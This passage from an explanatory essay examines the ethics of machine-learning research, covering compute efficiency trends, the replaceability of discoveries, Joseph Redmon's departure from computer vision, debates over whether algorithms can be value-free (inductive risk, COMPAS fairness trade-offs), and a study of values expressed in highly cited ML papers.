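Here k is the amount that extra computation adds to the score, and b is the quality of the training recipe. They put k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. For a fixed score, the computation needed therefore shrinks each year by a factor of

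e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

They could estimate k from only three families of models, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The recipe also includes the training data, so b doesn't measure algorithms alone.

Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to get 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Better methods aren't the only cause, since chips also improve and companies compete. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, perhaps because the first company to reach it can briefly charge a premium.

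AI companies attribute much of the recent growth in capabilities to methods. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated this growth. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time.

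Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on limits to progress based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is a model's average error at predicting text before later stages of training refine the model. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining. Companies that can forecast capability well enough to discuss limits on it have little basis for claiming that the general effect of their methods is unforeseeable.

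Their forecasts are incomplete. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

A better objection is that these figures describe the whole field, while an author publishes one paper. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small model, they found that most had saved less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so together they saved a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. They estimate that 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes: the move to the Transformer from an older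 kind of network for text, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data.

Patel and Han (2026) also think that algorithms in the narrow sense have contributed modestly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they paired public training recipes and datasets from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7, or about 24% a year. Their experiments were also small, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments underestimate the gains from methods like the Transformer.

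Most authors can therefore expect their method to save little or no computation, with a slight chance that it will save an enormous amount. They may not find out early, because an improvement that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small test. This uncertainty is no reason to count the method's expected effect as zero, and authors would be unlikely to describe its expected benefits as zero when applying for a grant.

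The most defensible version of the claim about foresight is that an author can predict that a general method will make capability cheaper and still have no idea whether the world will be better for it. Cheaper capability helps both hospitals and fraudsters that could not afford a model before. The users who matter most are those the old price kept out, and they may be a different mix from the existing users. Some effects have nothing to do with users' intentions. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that many proposed international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and that Kaplan's figures are bad news for these agreements because strong models may soon need less computation than the monitors look for.

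### If someone else would publish it anyway

Researchers often make the same discovery at about the same time, especially when many are trying to beat the same benchmark. If a rival would have published the method six months later, it seems unfair to hold the author responsible for everything people do with it.

It would be unfair to blame the author for every harmful use, but the author did make the method available six months earlier. Suppose that people use it 1,000 times a month for ten years, until something better replaces it, and that 900 of each month's uses are helpful and 100 harmful. That makes 12,000 harmful uses over the ten years. The author's decision to publish added six months of use, so the author is answerable for 600 harmful uses and can take credit for 5,400 helpful ones.

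Whether the paper did good on balance depends on how the two kinds of use compare. Count each helpful use as +1. If each harmful use counts as −5, six months of use is worth

6 × (900 − 5 × 100) = +2,400

If each harmful use counts as −10, the total is

6 × (900 − 10 × 100) = −600

A shorter head start brings the total harm and the total good closer to zero, but it can't turn a harmful method into a harmless one. Authors who reduce their share of the blame because someone else would have done the harm must reduce their share of the credit by just as much, since someone else would have done the good too.

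In practice nobody knows how long the head start is. If there is an even chance that a rival would have published in six months and an even chance that it would have taken three years, the expected head start is 21 months. Authors are also not the best judges of its length, because they have to tell reviewers that the work is original and may want to tell critics that it was inevitable. The timing of the head start can matter more than its length. If a privacy law takes effect in January, publishing a tracking method the previous July rather than in January gives people six months to use it before the law applies.

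This way of counting measures the difference an author makes, and some philosophers think morality involves more than that. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job in chemical and biological weapons research. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. This way of counting implies that George should accept. Williams thought that a theory that makes this answer so obvious leaves out George's relation to his own work.

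A problem also arises when everyone reasons in the same way. If ten teams are each a month ahead of the next, each can say that withholding its paper would delay the method by only a month, and all ten will publish. It takes a conference or a professional body, rather than a single team, to ask what would happen if all ten held back.

### Joseph Redmon leaves computer vision

Redmon, who created YOLO as a graduate student at the University of Washington, is the best-known researcher to have acted on these worries. The third YOLO paper ends with the question of what people will do with detectors now that they have them. It includes dark jokes about Google, Facebook and the military, and lists Google and the US Office of Naval Research as Redmon's funders in a footnote. He hoped that most people were using computer vision for pleasant things, like counting zebras in a national park, but wrote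 that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing".

In a TEDx talk the same year, Redmon said he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army was using his algorithms to help drones track targets, as *Code No Evil* recounts. An interview with him for Raw Data's *Training Computers to See* (2019) describes these as uses he had never envisioned. His case shows the two kinds of foresight coming apart. Redmon had not predicted the drones, but it takes no special insight to see that a navy might have a use for a fast way of finding objects in video. (Funding from the Office of Naval Research does not prove that it had drones in mind, since it pays for a lot of basic science.)

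On February 20, 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he had enjoyed it, but that its military uses and the threat to privacy "eventually became impossible to ignore". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the debate around the announcement. NeurIPS had just told authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that somebody should not submit because of its broader impact, and Redmon offered his own experience.

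Grosse argued that predicting AI's effects on society is difficult, takes expertise, and should be left to people who do it professionally. Redmon called this "a really bad argument". Grosse is right that a specialist in object detection has no training in sociology or military affairs. But his argument supports asking people with that training for help, and it works only if somebody consults them before the code is public. In 2018, Redmon had also asked only that researchers consider possible harm and look for ways to reduce it, which an amateur can at least begin to do.

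Others thought Redmon had drawn the wrong conclusion. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, suggested that Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness. Some suggested that he work only on medical images. *Code No Evil* comments that leaving may be less effective than helping to shape the field from within. Nobody has good evidence on which works better. Redmon had already tried speaking up, in a widely read paper and a public talk, and his departure seems to have drawn more attention to the question than either did.

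The remaining reply was that research would go on without Redmon, as The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* put it. Other researchers did continue the work, publishing *YOLOv4* (2020) in April, two months after his announcement. They reported gains of 10% in accuracy and 12% in speed over Redmon's last version, and wanted a detector that anyone could train on one ordinary graphics card. By June, the newsletter Import AI (2020) was describing a series of owners for YOLO and a dispute over the brand name.

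This is decent evidence that Redmon was replaceable, but it does not show that his leaving made no difference. His last version came out in April 2018, two years before its successor. If he had carried on, the improvements might have come sooner, and the military and everyone else would have had them for longer. Nobody can say how many months of delay, if any, his leaving caused. By the method of counting above, that delay is the effect of his decision, apart from its influence on other researchers.

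Redmon later returned to computer vision and is one of the main contributors to a model for interpreting satellite images, built at the Allen Institute for AI. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) says the model is for non-profit, humanitarian and environmental organisations, and that partners already use the accompanying platform for mangrove conservation and food security. The code and the trained model are public, so other people can use them too. But the team designed the training, the tests and the platform around those organisations' needs, so they have a better claim to have influenced the model's use than someone who builds a general detector.

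### An optimiser and a person-recognition method

The Olmo team trained their model with AdamW, a standard optimiser that many chatbot developers also use. Someone who designs an optimiser can truthfully say that it serves every kind of purpose and that other people choose among them. Nobody designing AdamW could have foreseen its use in work on mangroves specifically.

The average effect is easier to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser saved less than a factor of two, and *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about algorithmic progress, credits a newer optimiser called Muon with about two. Suppose that an optimiser does halve the computation needed. A company that keeps its budget the same can then do the equivalent of twice as much training, and by the formula of Ho and colleagues its model's score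 will rise by

0.168 × ln(2) ≈ 0.12

They estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 a year, so the optimiser is worth about two and a half months of progress. If another team would have found it six months later, everyone who adopts it is about two and a half months further ahead during those six months than they would have been. Unlike the Transformer, the optimisers that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to save about the same proportion at every scale, so there is less reason to think they favour the richest companies.

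Most of the neutrality argument holds here. It would be silly to blame the author for a particular fraud or drone strike, but it is wrong to claim that publishing has no moral weight. Publishing slightly advances everything that people do with trained models, and whether that is welcome depends on whether faster progress in AI is welcome.

Person re-identification is harder to defend as neutral because it involves locating someone, usually without asking them, whether that person is a lost child or a protester. A researcher who chooses this task has therefore chosen part of its purpose. But a police force or a shop chooses whom to search for, and the researcher is no more to blame for a stalker who uses the method than a locksmith who teaches a class is for a burglar among the students.

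The appeal to ignorance fails almost completely because, although an author can't know who will run the searches, the benchmark measures how often the searches will succeed. If a new method raises the share of correct first answers from 90% to 95%, it will correctly identify 500 more people in every 10,000 searches under similar conditions. Only some of them will be glad to be identified, and nobody has counted how many.

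Replaceability applies here as it does to the optimiser. Many groups compete on the same benchmarks, so the head start is probably short, and the author is answerable for a few months of extra searches. But all of those searches are for people, whereas the effects of a few months' head start on an optimiser are spread over every use of machine learning. An author might still defend the paper by arguing that the benefit to lost children outweighs the harm to protesters, or by building in limits on who can search and for how long, but either defence requires the author to say what the method is for.

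## Whether a learning algorithm can be free of values

The value-free ideal allows money, politics and ambition to influence which questions scientists study, but only epistemic values may influence how they judge the evidence. An author can meet this ideal by designing and testing a method impartially, and still share responsibility for how people use it.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas traces this division to the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers wanted to protect science from the violent cultural conflicts of the time. These philosophers distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist may get an idea from anywhere, from the context of justification, in which only reasons and evidence count.

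The ideal depends on the factual claim that scientists can, at least in principle, assess theories without making moral or social judgements. If they can't, it makes little sense to say that they should. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on how researchers explain the inner workings of neural networks, states this claim separately from the ideal. Two arguments against the ideal are meant to show that the claim is false.

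### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner made one of these arguments in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a moral question. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates the point with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if tests on samples make it equally probable that each batch is good, it could be reasonable to accept the bearings and reject the vaccine. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

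Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. Ratti and Russo recount her example, a study of whether an air pollutant is toxic. Scientists who wrongly conclude that it is toxic cause needless alarm and expensive regulation, but if they wrongly conclude that it is safe, people fall ill. With a fixed amount of data, reducing the risk of one mistake increases the risk of the other, so scientists have to weigh health against cost when they decide how much evidence to demand. Douglas argued that they also face such choices earlier, when they pick a method or describe their data.

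In machine learning the weighing takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have the disease. Two classifiers make different mistakes:

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 95% | 50 | 410 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 93% | 70 | 160 |

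A is more accurate, but B is much better if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. To find where the ranking flips, let a miss cost r false alarms. The two classifiers are equally good when

40r + 10 = 10r + 60

which gives r = 5/3. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 5/3 as bad as a false alarm should prefer B. Ranking by accuracy doesn't avoid the question, because it sets r to 1.

The same reasoning gives a rule for individual patients. If a patient has the disease with probability p, raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive. Staying silent has an expected cost of p · c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative. It is therefore better to raise the alarm when

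p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

A and B could even be one model with two thresholds. A raises 70 alarms and B raises 150. If B's alarms include all of A's, the extra 80 include 30 people with the disease, or 37.5%. That is exactly the break-even rate if a miss is 5/3 as bad as a false alarm. We can calculate the 37.5% from the data, but deciding whether it is high enough to act on requires a judgment about how bad each error is.

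### Which values count as epistemic

Helen Longino questioned the values that the ideal permits. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities of a good theory, which philosophers came to call epistemic values: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. In the 1990s Longino drew up a different list from feminist work on science. She proposed novelty in place of agreement with accepted theories, and recognising many different kinds of thing in place of simplicity. If accepted theories have ignored women, preferring theories that agree with them will help to keep women ignored. Longino concluded that choosing Kuhn's list also means taking a side.

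In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson illustrates this with the sleeping pill Ambien. American regulators approved it in 1992 with one recommended dose for everyone, because the trials had not accounted for average metabolic differences between men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson argues that researchers had treated the male body as the standard case because this made their theory simpler, and that by preferring simplicity they brought an existing social hierarchy into the science.

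A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that the researchers simply got the facts wrong, and that accuracy, which is on Kuhn's list, was reason enough to correct them. But accuracy doesn't determine how much to spend looking for differences, or in whom to look for them. Someone had to judge that a possible risk to women was worth the cost of a larger trial.

### Johnson's argument, premise by premise

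Johnson grants that data reflect social injustice and that engineers work under commercial pressure. Her question is whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could build a value-free algorithm. She has in mind programs that learn from real data and help to make decisions about people. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning program makes inductive inferences, which means that its conclusions go beyond its data.
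2. Any finite set of data fits more than one conclusion. Philosophers call this underdetermination.
3. Designers therefore need assumptions that the data do not supply.
4. The value-free ideal permits these assumptions only if they rest on epistemic values.
5. Nobody can separate epistemic values from the others without making a moral or social judgement.
6. Any inductive conclusion may be wrong, and deciding how much error to tolerate takes a moral judgement.
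7. So these programs cannot be value-free, even in principle.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. For example, the number after 2 and 4 might be 6 (if the rule is to add two) or 8 (if the rule is to double), and more than one rule would still fit if there were more examples.

Johnson defends the fifth step with two versions of Longino's argument. In the first, people need social or political reasons to justify preferring one list of values to the other. In the second, a value that seems neutral becomes political in a particular setting, as simplicity did in the Ambien trials. The sixth step applies Rudner's argument to software. A self-driving car, for example, has to detect people far more reliably than a program that switches on office lights.

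Her main case is COMPAS, a commercial program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black defendants future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. It also mislabelled white defendants as low-risk more often than black ones. Yet COMPAS met another standard of fairness, since defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate whatever their race.

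Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no tool can meet all such standards at once, apart from special cases. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of "high risk" labels that prove right, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly labels "high risk" is then

f = (p / (1 − p)) · ((1 − v) / v) · (1 − m)

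Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of the people who get the label reoffend (v) and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders (m). If half of the first group reoffend, 30% of its members who will not reoffend still get the label (f). If a fifth of the second group reoffend, f is 7.5%. People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get the label if they are in the first group. Somebody has to decide which of these three rates to let differ between the groups.

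Johnson does not say which. People who want equal rates of false alarms argue that a mistake does more harm to black defendants, who already bear more of the burdens of the justice system. People who support the tool argue that unaided judges would be more biased. As she points out, both sides are arguing about the harm that errors do, so measuring accuracy cannot settle the dispute. The case is strong evidence about a finished model that courts use, but weaker evidence about the general technique behind it, which could also be used to estimate the heights of trees.

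### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. The statement "this vaccine contains no active virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A physician inoculating a child needs to be surer of it than a veterinarian inoculating a monkey, so any single standard of acceptance will be too lax for the child or too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report one probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide what to do.

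One of the strongest defences of purpose-neutral research is that it leaves decisions to the people who know how serious a mistake would be. A researcher developing a general classification method doesn't know whether people will use it on X-rays or on holiday photographs, and so can't know how much its mistakes will matter. But the researcher can make the method produce probabilities and check them, for instance by seeing whether 30% of the cases given a 30% chance turn out positive. A doctor can then act at a probability of 9%, and the owner of a photo album at 50%.

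Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept those hypotheses either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections and admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal. Johnson suggests that Jeffrey's view may fit computers better than scientists, since people are bad at keeping exact degrees of belief. Her main answer is that most learning programs don't stop at probabilities, because people use them to classify things and automate decisions. This is a good answer for finished products, but researchers writing a methods paper can often stop at the probability.

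Users may treat a probability as more than one input among several. The maker of COMPAS puts the score in the first of five steps, ahead of interpretation and planning, which it leaves to practitioners, but Johnson cites research showing that such scores sway judges. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Risk scores raise the same difficulty. Ratti and Russo point out that a score is just a number until a cut-off turns it into "high risk" or "low risk". A company that sets the cut-off therefore makes part of the judge's decision.

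In his reply, Jeffrey also says little about how a developer should arrive at the probability, starting with which loss function to use. Suppose an event happens after one model gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. Under squared error, their losses are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.99² ≈ 0.98, so the second model's loss is about a fifth higher. Under logarithmic loss, −ln(p), the losses are 2.3 and 4.6, so the second model's is twice as high. A perfect model would do best under either loss, but real models have to be wrong somewhere, and a developer who picks the logarithmic loss is choosing to be especially careful about giving events very low probabilities.

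The data determine which outcome a predicted probability refers to. Recidivism tools learn from records of rearrest. The statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, whose work Johnson discusses, warn that rearrest is an imperfect stand-in for crime and reflects bias against black people. Even a well-checked probability of rearrest could therefore be a poor guide to who commits crimes. Johndrow and Lum designed a method that makes predictions independent of race, and left policymakers and ethicists to judge whether that is the right aim. Johnson approves of leaving the choice open, but doubts that the same aim suits every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men, for example, so equal predictions for men and women would probably be a mistake.

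The population matters as well. Suppose that 10% of the people in the training data have a disease, and that patients with a certain score have it 37.5% of the time. A clinic then uses the model in a place where only 2% have the disease and nothing else is different. For patients with that score, the odds of having the disease fall from 0.6 to

0.6 × (2/98) / (10/90) ≈ 0.11

which is a probability of about 10%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should act above 17%, so the reported figure would lead it to treat people it should leave alone. Changing the threshold won't help unless somebody tells the clinic where the probability came from. Under Jeffrey's proposal, then, an author may leave out the use but still has to describe the data and the population.

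### What underdetermination proves

Tom Sterkenburg replied to Johnson in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025). He agrees that machine learning is not value-free, but he thinks she concludes this too quickly. Underdetermination shows that designers must add assumptions to the data, but not that these assumptions express values, because they may be beliefs about the facts.

Sterkenburg separates a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that suit the rule to a particular task. (The word "bias" implies no criticism here.) The basic rule is to choose, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. This rule has a mathematical justification. The 95% bound for test scores also holds for training scores if the candidates are fixed before anyone looks at the data. With 1,000 candidates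 and 10,000 examples, the margin is again 2.3 percentage points, so the chosen model can be at most 4.6 points worse than the best candidate. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases, but it applies equally to sorting letters and setting bail.

The guarantee leaves open whether the best candidate is any good, and the no-free-lunch theorems bear on that question. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of them in the 1990s, and Wolpert took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2021) explains them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Any prediction rule gets all three days right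 in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories and no days right in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is right half the time, because each prediction comes true in half of the histories still possible.

This average treats all eight histories as equally likely. That amounts to assuming that earlier mornings contain no information about later ones, which makes learning impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to assume this. They defend the more modest conclusion that no algorithm can do well in every possible situation from data alone, so every algorithm needs an inductive bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that theorists can justify a learning rule relative to a set of candidate models, but can't show that any set works in all circumstances.

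In 2021, Ravit Dotan used the theorems to argue against the value-free ideal. She claimed that accuracy can't decide between hypotheses without further assumptions, and that simplicity and the other epistemic values can't help if they are justified only because they lead to accuracy. She concluded that moral and social values are natural candidates for guiding the choice. Sterkenburg replies that knowledge of the subject can guide it too.

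His example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits, using zip codes from mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office. The team thought that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, so the network reuses the same small detectors across the whole image. A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels has 25 adjustable weights, even if it is used at 64 positions, whereas separate detectors for those positions would need 1,600. Fewer weights mean fewer candidate models and so a better guarantee. The design assumes something about images, and whether that assumption is true does not depend on anyone's opinion of the postal service.

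Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, uses the term "theory-free ideal" for the belief that machine learning lets scientists do without theory. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies on biological knowledge, although it might seem to support that belief. For instance, it uses the knowledge that parts of a protein that tend to change together across species may be touching. Its designers also wrote the chemistry of proteins into the loss function.

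Andrews contrasts this case with a popular way of studying gene activity, which reduces measurements with hundreds of thousands of dimensions to a flat, colourful plot. Its supporters recommend it for its freedom from human assumptions. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew, the plot lost the shape and showed groups that did not exist. The method contained assumptions that its users had not examined. Andrews takes no side on the value-free ideal, and the two cases don't settle it, but they do support Sterkenburg's point that knowledge of the subject can fill the gap between data and conclusions.

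Johnson could answer that beliefs about images or proteins need justifying in turn, and so on without end. She suggests that people stop this regress for practical reasons, which would make learning depend on values after all. Sterkenburg observes that if nothing can ultimately justify learning from experience, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, then moral values can't justify it either. This seems right, since a commitment to fairness is no evidence that an image of a 7 still shows a 7 when the digit moves one pixel to the left.

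Sterkenburg then finds other judgements in the details. LeCun's team wanted as few mistakes as possible, but gradient descent can't minimise a count of mistakes, because the count changes in jumps, so they used squared error instead. They also had to pick starting values for the weights. The evidence did not force these choices, and convenience influenced them. Theorists, too, assume independent examples partly because it makes the mathematics easier. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with moral and social values. The answer matters because saving computer time and protecting women from an overdose are both non-epistemic aims, but few people would call an algorithm political merely because it was designed to save computer time.

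He also admits that designing an algorithm is hard to separate from defining its task, since the loss function belongs to both. He does not try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which he says most philosophers regard as the strongest.

### An algorithm, a benchmark and a deployed system

Value-free design is most plausible for a general learning algorithm that leaves others to choose the loss function and the candidate models. No algorithm learns without assumptions, and designers settle some details for reasons unrelated to truth, but nobody has shown that those reasons must include moral or social values. Value-free design is less plausible when an author publishes a working program with the choices already made. If its default threshold is 50%, for example, the program treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad until somebody changes the setting.

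A benchmark can't leave as much undecided, because it has to rank methods. Some rankings don't depend on which kind of error is worse. A classifier with ten misses and ten false alarms, for example, beats both A and B however the two errors are weighted. But when methods trade one kind of error for another, any single score includes a judgement about which is worse. Organisers can avoid that judgement by reporting the two error rates separately, though they still choose the cases and the labels.

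Drawing conclusions from the scores carries its own risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams tried to predict how people's lives would turn out and mostly did badly. Governments that wrongly conclude life outcomes are unpredictable may pass up policies that would have worked better, while those that wrongly conclude they are predictable may waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. The paper judges that the contest was careful enough for its results to count as a warning against relying on such predictions. Giving that warning involves weighing one mistake against the other, even though the scores themselves are matters of fact.

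The case against value-freedom is strongest for deployed systems, because they trigger actions and somebody has therefore set a threshold, whether or not they thought about the consequences. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning and asks instead which values are legitimate. It proposes judging a system by whether it is adequate for its purpose. It mentions a program for classifying pastries that later learned to identify cancer cells, and whether that program is good enough depends on which job it will do.

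A deployed system involves value judgements besides the choice of threshold. Ratti and Russo argue that risk scores in sentencing promote one view of punishment, whatever variables they include. A forecast of reoffending is useful to a judge who punishes to prevent crime. Other judges think a sentence should match the seriousness of the offence and the offender's guilt, and the score measures neither, wherever the threshold is set.

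## What machine learning papers treat as merits, and where the methods go

The philosophical case against value-freedom concerns what researchers can avoid in principle, so it can't show which values they favour. To identify those values, Birhane and colleagues annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions of the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

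### What authors praise

The six annotators borrowed a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a value is a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. A sentence that recommends a method because it runs faster therefore counts as an expression of efficiency as a value. The team began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, annotated ten papers together, and added a new value whenever a sentence expressed one that was not on the list. They then worked through all 100 papers and identified 59 values.

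Performance appears in 96% of the papers, generalization (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons, even though the annotators looked for ethical values from the start.

They also graded how each paper connected its project to a need in society, and how it dealt with possible harm:

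| Grade | Need in society | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 68% | 98% |
| Bare mention | 17% | 1% |
| Some justification or discussion | 11% | 1% |
| Rigorous justification, or discussion that deepens understanding | 4% | 0% |

Finally, they recorded who employed and funded the authors. The share of papers with at least one author employed by a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The share with ties to companies through either employment or funding rose from 45% to 79%. The share with authors from the largest technology firms, such as Google and Microsoft, rose from 13% to 47%.

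### How well the annotators agreed

Two people annotated each of 40 papers, so that the team could compare their answers. On values, they agreed 87% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because most sentences don't express most values, and two people who rarely tick a box will often agree by luck. Researchers correct for luck with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators each tick a value for a random 10% of papers, they will agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of papers. If their observed agreement is 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

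Birhane and colleagues report moderate agreement on the values in each paper, with a score of 0.45 on a version of the kappa statistic. Kappa was 0.60 for needs in society and 0.79 for possible harm, though the last figure depends on very few cases, since only two papers mentioned harm.

They answer that their conclusions are about the whole set of papers rather than any single one. The annotators' rankings of the values by how common they were matched well (0.80, where 1 means identical). This is a good answer for large differences. If the annotators had wrongly credited ten papers with valuing performance, the true figure would be 86%, and justice would still be at zero. The answer doesn't help with small differences, so the order of generalization, past work, quantitative evidence and efficiency, which are within five points of each other, means little.

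The number of values also depends on how finely one divides them. An earlier version of the analysis, in Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), has 67. Other writers still quote superseded figures, such as the 87% for performance in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022).

### Whether these values centralise power

Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define their main values in ways that centralise power, that is, in ways that benefit the already powerful and neglect the least advantaged. This is an interpretation of the counts, and efficiency is their strongest example. Of the papers that value efficiency, only 15% value methods that need few resources. Many offer evidence that a method can scale up to larger models or datasets, but none offers evidence that it can help communities with few resources. Birhane and colleagues compare this to the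 Jevons paradox, in which people who learn to use a resource more efficiently end up using more of it.

However, an author's stated reason for wanting efficiency doesn't determine who will benefit from it. Birhane and colleagues illustrate efficiency with randomly selected sentences from papers. One praises a training system for scaling to thousands of machines, which few organisations have. Another praises an image classifier that needs 8.4 times fewer parameters than its best rival and runs 6.1 times faster, which would help someone with one old computer.

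It is also unclear who gains more when a method makes training more efficient. Suppose a university can buy 1 unit of computation and a company can buy 100. If a new method halves the computation needed for training, the university can do what used to take 2 units and the company what used to take 200. The company still has 100 times as much, but the difference between them has grown from 99 units to 198, and the university can now run a project that used to need 1.5 units. The company may have gained more if power comes from having the best model, but the university has gained more if people mostly need a model that is good enough for their own work.

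Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has saved far more computation at large scales than at small ones. This is better evidence of centralisation than the wording of papers, because it concerns an effect of the methods. The argument for centralisation is also fairly direct for large datasets, since somebody has to pay to collect and process them. It is much weaker for novelty or building on past work, which researchers in poorer institutions can value just as easily.

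The rise in corporate ties is consistent with the interpretation, as Birhane and colleagues say, but it doesn't show what caused what. They cite an automated count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who found corporate authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, well below the 55% among the most cited papers. Researchers may admire company papers because they already prized results that take a lot of computing power, or companies may have taught them to prize such results. Comparing the values in the two periods would help distinguish these explanations, but the published percentages combine the two periods.

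### Admired papers and ordinary ones

Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the field values. They describe their work as a close study of these particular papers and leave it to others to find out how far the results generalise.

Choosing the most cited papers could still exaggerate how much machine learning research neglects society. Researchers in every field can cite a paper on an optimiser, whereas a paper on forest height will mostly be cited by people who study forests. The most cited papers would then tend to be purpose-neutral even if most papers weren't.

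Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, examined 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They used a language model to extract each paper's main research question and a classifier to decide whether the question concerned society. Only 12% of the papers had such a question, with no clear trend over time. The share was 8% for teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists.

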